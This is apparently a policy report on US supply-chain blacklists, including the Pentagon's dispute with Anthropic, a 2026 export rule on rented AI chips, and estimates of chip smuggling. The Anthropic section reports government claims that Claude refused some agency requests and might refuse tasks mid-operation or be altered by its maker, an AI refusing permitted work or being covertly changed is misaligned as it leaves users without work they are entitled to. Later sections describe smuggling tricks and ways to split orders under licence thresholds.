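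| Power or list | Keeper | Test | Review | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Secretary of Defense | An adversary may subvert a national security system | No fixed period | In force; a court set aside its use against Anthropic |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of each executive agency | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Yearly | In force; a court upheld its use against Anthropic |
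| Section 1260H list | Secretary of Defense | A Chinese military company operates in the United States | Yearly, through 2030 | 188 companies |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal Acquisition Security Council | An AI system comes from an adversary country | Every 180 days | Proposed |

### Xiaomi, DJI and Hesai

In January 2021 the Defense Department put the Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi on a forerunner of the Section 1260H list, which under an executive order then in force would have stopped Americans from investing in the company. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington blocked the listing that March. The department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award its founder had received for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Contreras observed that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that hundreds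 of other entrepreneurs had received the award. He also held that being "affiliated" with the Chinese military required some form of control, which the department had not shown. The department dropped the listing in May.

The drone maker DJI lost on evidence that looks rather similar. A Chinese planning agency had recognised it as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, a status that came with tax breaks and subsidies. Section 1260H, which Congress passed in 2021, covers companies that knowingly receive Chinese government assistance through science programmes tied to military planning. A district court upheld DJI's listing in September 2025. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for a three-judge appeals panel in Washington in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, agreed that officials could infer from a single news article that DJI was receiving the benefits.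 DJI's lawyers said it had never received any assistance through the scheme, but an unsupported statement in a brief could not outweigh the article. Officials also did not have to explain why they had not listed Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same status.

Under these rulings, officials need only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Judges uphold a finding that meets this low standard even if they would have reached a different one.

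Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, also lost in the district court, in July 2025. The judge accepted an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a Chinese military electronics group, although the Pentagon added it to the record only three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment. The Pentagon blamed an administrative error, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

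Both companies then partly won their appeals in August 2026. In DJI's case, the department had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, leaving only the heading. The district judge did not read the classified version and instead constructed a justification from other parts of the report. The appeals court ruled that judges may assess only the reasons an agency actually gave, and sent the case back so that the lower court could examine the classified pages.

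The court also rejected DJI's complaint that it had received no advance notice. Four days later, it decided in favour of Hesai, which had made the same complaint in its own appeal. The US Constitution guarantees notice and a hearing only when the government takes away something the Constitution protects, and damage to reputation alone does not qualify. A company must also show either that the listing excludes it from government contracts or that the listing has largely shut it out of its trade. DJI argued only the second, which it had little hope of proving because, by one estimate, it had 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Hesai argued the first. The listing bars both companies from the same contracts, so the outcomes differed because their lawyers chose different arguments.

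In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the department must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. But the court left Hesai on the list while the department repeats the process. Officials had also listed Hesai again in June 2026, this time with published reasons.

The drug-services company WuXi AppTec got faster relief. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the Washington district court blocked enforcement of its listing on 7 August 2026 while its case continues, after finding all three of the department's reasons factually deficient. A listed company can therefore still win on the facts, as Xiaomi did.

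### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The fullest public account of its dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, is Judge Rita Lin's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while those terms were in force.

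In autumn 2025 the department insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production needed for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

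The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for the change. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under both laws on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

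Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions and was using the negotiations for publicity. He later explained that the approval role referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the department called in real time. The government also cited an executive's question about Claude's use in an operation, and Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

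Anthropic replied that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it. A new version must pass the department's own tests before it replaces the old one. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation. The government submitted no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and later dropped that claim. Its remaining concern was that the company might secretly build its own policies into a future model.

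The government's position does not depend on sabotage, though. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical military AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders could reasonably worry that a model would refuse a task during a battle, even if the refusal came from a sincere safety policy.

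### Opposite rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over § 3252 and directly in the appeals court in Washington over § 4713. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that they weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict. The department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

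Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the company did not fit § 3252's definition of a risk from an "adversary", that the department had admitted procedural errors, and that nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with a supplier. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing and retaliated against it for its public statements. The department could still choose another AI supplier.

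On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that § 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges training Claude not to perform some tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. The judges did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252, because that section's wording implies hostility more clearly than § 4713's does.

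Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should carry the same sense of deception or subversion as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," which precede it in the statute. Otherwise, officials could exclude any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction they disliked. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review, gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reading is more literal, but Henderson's better explains why Congress used the word in a law about sabotage.

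The courts applied different laws, but they disagreed about retaliation because they read the facts differently. Lin emphasised that the department had accepted the restrictions for two years, and that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal, with official statements attacking the company's "arrogance" and ideology. She also thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract or considered compelling the company to supply Claude. The Washington majority saw a contract dispute, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal and the department had kept seeking a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

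The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin examined the formal designation, the presidential order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings. The order and the ban went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems, which made it easier to infer a punitive motive. The § 4713 designation covers only defence work.

The § 4713 designation remains in force. The department can continue removing Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use it in performing their defence contracts, although it's unclear whether that covers, for example, an accounting tool built on Claude. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk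 Suit Rehearing Bid*, Law360, 2026).

### Secrecy, speed and the right to answer

Officials say they sometimes need to act on secret evidence and before a company can prepare. Publishing intelligence could reveal how they obtained it. In the Hesai case, the department argued that companies with advance notice might spin off assets or hide their owners. That worry is reasonable, given how Inspur and others restructured around the Entity List, though Inspur did so after officials listed its parent, and a hearing beforehand would not have prevented it. Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was under scrutiny, and the department couldn't explain how notice would have increased its incentive to hide anything.

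Speed also matters less to a buyer than to an export regulator. A foreign company can stockpile chips before an export ban begins, but a government can stop buying while it hears the supplier's answer. Speed matters more when the product is already in the government's systems, because a hostile supplier with advance warning might sabotage it. The appeals court allows officials to postpone notice if they show a specific need, and they don't have to disclose classified material to the company. A 2024 amendment lets them show that material to the judge alone, but then the company can't correct errors in it.

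Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to judge when a hearing is worth the delay. Lin thought a hearing would have cleared up the department's basic misunderstanding about access to installed models. The Washington majority accepted the Secretary's finding of urgency and thought it was enough for Anthropic to respond afterwards. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as concluding that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision. Five weeks earlier, in Hesai's case, other judges on the same court had refused to assume this. Anthropic also argued that the claimed urgency contradicted the department's wish to keep using Claude for six months. The department could answer that replacing software takes time even when the decision is urgent.

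Delay can also hurt a lawful company that eventually wins in court. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Washington judges doubted that the label had done much lasting harm, noting reports that Anthropic's valuation had since passed $900 billion. A smaller supplier might not survive long enough to get a ruling. Xiaomi waited about two months for its injunction. Hesai waited more than two years for the appeals court to recognise its right to respond, and is still on the list.

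## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Export controls mostly govern goods that move, and a company that rents a chip over the internet never takes delivery of it. For several years, Chinese developers that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could therefore use them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for much of this business. The rule lists no companies, unlike the Entity List, so chip sellers and data centres have to work out for themselves which customers it covers.

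### How renting got round the chip ban

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips meant for any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. Demand then moved to China's neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which was also a leading customer of Oracle and Google.

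This looked lawful at the time. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export regulations.

The Commerce Department first tried to regulate rented computing power in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia servers.

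The AI Diffusion Rule was much more ambitious. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It sorted countries into tiers, capped the number of chips that many of them could import, and controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals it.

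Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025. The statement made it a red flag to supply chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers, since the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A red flag obliges a seller to look further but does not ban the sale. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Neither step clearly stopped those subsidiaries from renting computing power.

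### What needs a licence

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to anyone who exports an advanced AI chip or a server containing one, or passes it on abroad. They need a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP. These countries are Macau and the 22 under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

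A customer's nationality depends on its **headquarters and ultimate parent**, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. Sellers have no list of such subsidiaries to check. BIS also expects sellers to ask about "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight says these questions may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent". A Singapore company with a Chinese founder and no Chinese parent would then be hard to classify.

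An H100 scores about 16,000 TPP, so the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100s, and a customer with 749 is just under it. At full speed, 749 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 4.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic for a large cluster, the yearly total is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about 3% of the computation used to train Grok 4. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, as many do, the chips would run half as fast and the total would fall just below the European threshold.

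At that rate, training a model the size of Grok 4 from scratch would take about 30 years. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, and even a run using 1% of Grok 4's computation would take the 749 chips only about four months. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese developer from renting a frontier training run from one provider, but it leaves room for substantial fine-tuning and experiment. It restricts how much computing power a customer has at one time, but not how long the customer keeps it. WilmerHale nevertheless calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order.

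It is less clear whose computing power counts towards the total. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access of all restricted companies at a data centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount a data centre provides to a single restricted company. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit on the first reading, but each would be well below it on the second.

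The total also covers linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator can't put 400 chips in each of two linked centres and count them separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest.

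Using **intermediaries** doesn't avoid the limit either, because the rule covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company. BIS says this includes a data centre whose customer is, say, a Japanese company that trains models for a Chinese one, helps to train them or supplies it with models. The last category could be very wide, and might include a European developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells a Chinese firm access to its chatbot.

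The rule has one exception, for data centres that serve restricted companies only with "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. The exception matters to companies such as ByteDance. It excludes any system that generates new content, and using it requires filing a report with BIS. But the same chips can run a recommender by day and train a language model at night, and BIS would have to rely on the operator's word or an inspection to know how they were being used.

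Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Those that started providing it later get no transition period.

### Five more countries and the approved designers

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS judges the risk of diversion in these five countries to be unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose trade privileges.

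Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier reports each month's sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the type, performance and quantity of the chips, and the date. After a year or two, BIS should have a fairly detailed record of the chips that American companies have received in these countries. Because the reports don't have to include serial numbers, officials could compare a company's total with what they found in its data centre but could not trace a particular missing chip.

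The exemption applies only to this destination licence. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without that licence, but it still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance. The rule also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because a licence depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The 2024 proposal for customer checks would have covered a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

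Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates also now needs licences, except for transactions that involve only preapproved parties. BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies in July 2026.

Another part of the rule covers chips that one company designs and another manufactures. Without it, a Chinese designer could order AI chips from TSMC through a foreign front company. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that advanced processors were restricted data centre chips unless they could show otherwise. Designers on BIS's approved list and "authorised" designers avoid the presumption. Authorised status depends partly on where the company is headquartered. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that these requirements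 were still in effect, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

For designers from China, the five countries and various others, the November rule removes two ways in which manufacturers could overcome the presumption. It also requires manufacturers everywhere to get a licence to ship these chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Israeli designers cannot be authorised because Israel is outside the group of eligible countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved by name.

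### Sellers as the enforcers

Neither BIS, Nvidia nor the company that assembles Nvidia's chips into servers can see who logs in to a data centre in Johor, but the rule makes the two companies responsible for asking. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control any of its customers, and keep the records.

If the data centre can't or won't answer, that is a red flag the seller must resolve before shipping. Otherwise BIS will presume that the seller knew the chips were for a prohibited use. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller gains nothing by avoiding the question. When a sale needs no licence, the seller must still warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements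 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Sellers have good reason to be careful. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for shipping $126 million of machines to a listed Chinese company through South Korea. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). A chip seller facing that risk may drop a customer whose ownership is unclear. The customer would have no list entry to contest and no committee to petition, and might never learn why the seller refused.

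The checks also depend on people who profit from the sale. The data centre has to report honestly on customers it wants to keep, and the seller also wants the answers to be satisfactory. Careful false answers could protect the seller while a prohibited customer used the chips. BIS would have to examine the data centre's own records to discover this, and in most countries it would need the local government's help.

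Customer checks had already become a condition of selling some chips to China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which matches the H100's computing power but has more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule caps the volume going to China at half of what goes to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to stop unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

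A Chinese company therefore guards the chips against other Chinese companies, and the Chinese government can decide whether American inspectors get in. Rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer, whereas a buyer in Shanghai keeps the hardware. Allowing H200 sales to China while restricting the rental of 750 H200s abroad seems to make sense only if US officials use the licences to choose the customers. Both policies provide for case-by-case review, so their effects depend largely on decisions that BIS has yet to make.

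### A landlord, a split order and a change of customer

A **colocation landlord** rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who install their own servers. YTL, the Malaysian data centre company in the Megaspeed case, described its role this way. The landlord cannot see who uses the machines, but the rule can still work reasonably well. When a tenant orders more chips, the seller can ask for the tenant's customer records, and the sale should stop if the tenant refuses.

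It is weaker when the tenant has all the chips it needs. WilmerHale reads the licence requirement as applying to anyone in possession of the hardware or responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A landlord might reply that it possesses only the building. Even if BIS disagreed, it would have to show that the landlord knew about the prohibited use. Landlords could protect themselves by requiring disclosure in their leases, but existing contracts may not let them demand it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) raises a similar concern about long-term contracts for computing capacity.

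**Splitting an order** among several providers is a more serious problem. The table shows some arrangements a Beijing company might make using H100s in a country outside the five.

| What the company rents | Total TPP | Does the remote-access control require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 of the 5,000 chips at one site | 11.2 million | No |
| 800 of the 5,000 chips at one site | 12.8 million | Yes, because it exceeds the threshold |
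| 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.8 million | Yes, because the sites count together |
| 700 of the 1,000 chips at one site | 11.2 million | Not under the new threshold, but yes on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
| 700 of the 5,000 chips at each of four unconnected providers | 44.8 million | Probably not |

The fourth arrangement needs a licence because BIS now interprets the 2023 rule to cover chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Small data centres with one dominant Chinese customer therefore can't rely on the 12 million threshold.

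In the fifth arrangement the company has 2,800 H100s, almost four times the limit. It could use them to run a finished model for its customers with little loss, because each site can answer requests on its own. Training one large model across the four sites would be slower. BIS might argue that the company had linked the sites by connecting its rented machines over the internet, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips and would have no reason to know about the others. The rule does not require providers to compare customer lists, and BIS has no general register of rentals that officials could use to add up the four contracts.

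The third problem is a **change of use after installation**. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips haven't moved, but the rule treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", and whoever makes the change needs a licence. The original seller is not at fault if it gave the required warning and did not know what would happen. It's possible that only the data centre and its customers will know about the change until the centre orders more chips, when the next seller has to ask who uses the old ones. An operator that never orders again may escape notice, though BIS can still put it on the Entity List if the rental comes to light.

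### Whether BIS had the power to do this

WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows BIS to regulate computing power as a service. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing suggests that the agency had the same doubt. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access to technology such as AI chips, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

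BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that a Chinese company that needs a licence to buy chips should not be able to get the same computing power by renting them in a neighbouring country. BIS also warns that models trained this way could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. Its best answer on the legal point is that the rule regulates hardware. The export regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, which fits the Japanese example above quite well.

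The definition doesn't fit the 90-day clause well, because a data centre that was serving Chinese customers before 19 November and continues to do so has not changed the use of anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the transition licences would lift. The real sanction may be the threat of "future export restrictions", since BIS can refuse the operator more chips even if it can't punish the existing contract.

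The most contentious part of the rule is BIS's position that the 2023 rule already covered chips exported for a Chinese company that was the main remote user, because it applied to exports "for" such a company as well as exports to it. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about earlier deployments contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that the ban had always existed. BIS's reading of "for" is possible, but its conduct counts against it. When it addressed cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers in May 2025, it described a red flag and a risk of listing, which would have been odd if the practice was already illegal.

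Companies now have to decide whether to disclose conduct that they thought was lawful. Bosch, the German engineering company, disclosed unlicensed sales of about $72 million to Huawei and paid BIS a penalty of half that amount, far less relative to sales than Applied Materials paid. The cases differ in other ways, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison gives some idea of how much it might reduce a penalty.

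Industry's other objections resemble those it raised against the Affiliates Rule in 2025. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, complained in its formal comments that exporters could not get reliable ownership data in some places (USCBC, 2025). The new rule also covers the owners of a customer's customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that controls imposed by one country alone lose their effect over time and put that country's companies at a disadvantage (SIA, 2025). A data centre that wants Chinese customers could buy Huawei chips instead. For now Huawei makes too few to replace much of the Nvidia capacity abroad, though its output is growing.

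Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime.

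## Checking where exported chips are: smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The November rule deals with chips that stay abroad while Chinese customers use them over the internet. Smugglers take the chips themselves into China, usually after a buyer in a third country has imported them legally. To catch them, BIS has to find out that a chip has left the place named in its paperwork, and so far it has relied on visits, tips and sellers' records. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill, would require some proof that exported chips have not gone to China.

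### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published totals come from models. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an early estimate for 2024, with a median of around 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model assumes two main routes. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them, while front companies that operate as real cloud providers buy large lots and pass on some of the chips. CNAS gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from every range and calculates the total. The median is the middle one of those totals.

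Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined (90% confidence). The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed twelve alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that sum. One, in which prosecutors have charged staff of the American server maker Supermicro, accounts for 141,000. The other, Megaspeed, accounts for 111,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

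Epoch AI then discounted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling produces most of the spread in the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 of the listed chips reached China. If the known cases are 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At 25%, Epoch AI's middle value, it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. The middle value draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The detection rate for chip smuggling may be quite different, and Epoch AI gives its upper limit as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

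Dealers in China advertise restricted chips fairly openly, since selling them is not a crime there. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces in a search that was not exhaustive. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these gives a range of about 8,000 to 1.8 million chips, so this method can't be precise either. Epoch AI also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

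The export method gives a median of 530,000 and the dealer method 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random results from the two, which narrows the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). This narrowing would be reasonable if the methods' errors were independent, but the methods share some evidence, and the same Supermicro server could count as both a diverted export and a dealer's stock. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

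Trade statistics offer a cruder check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is very large.

Records that name the chips show much less smuggling than the models estimate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. But searching these records misses chips shipped under false descriptions, and some smugglers have described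 servers as tea or toys.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the Supermicro case

The firmest evidence of smuggling is the guilty plea that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, entered in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the value of the H100 and H200 chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export over about seven months at $160 million or more. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The Wire China reports that Hsu had agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from Lenovo. Lenovo says that he falsified his identity and paperwork and that it was making an ordinary domestic sale. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the order. Headline figures can include attempted exports, so they can be several times larger than the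 amount smuggled.

The Justice Department named the investigation Operation Gatekeeper and charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that straw buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. The chips went to American warehouses, where Gong's workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

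Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) calls these "sham inspections". Prosecutors say that after federal officers detained some of the equipment, Yuan discussed what story would get it released. These allegations were unproven when the department announced them in December 2025.

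In a far larger case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw in March 2026, along with a manager in Taiwan and a contractor. They did not charge the company. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that servers assembled in the United States went through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China. According to Converge Digest's summary of the indictment, the defendants used false records, staged inspections and thousands of "dummy" servers.

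The widely reported figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that the other company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth went to China. They also say the buyer had nowhere to store or use most of what it ordered, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

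Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By then, several news organisations had described large smuggling deals, and Hsu's plea has since confirmed that at least one network existed. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced measures against "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lied about what he knew. Hsu's plea doesn't settle whether he did, because Hsu deceived his supplier.

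### Inspections, money and informers

If the Supermicro charges are accurate, BIS's end-use checks are fairly easy to defeat, because an inspector who counts servers will also count dummies. Companies' own inspections have the same weakness. According to a news report quoted by Epoch AI, one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The account comes from a smuggler, so it may be embellished.

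Chips sold through several companies are also harder to track, since the manufacturer may know only the first buyer. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in a Shanghai data centre in 2026. Their maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

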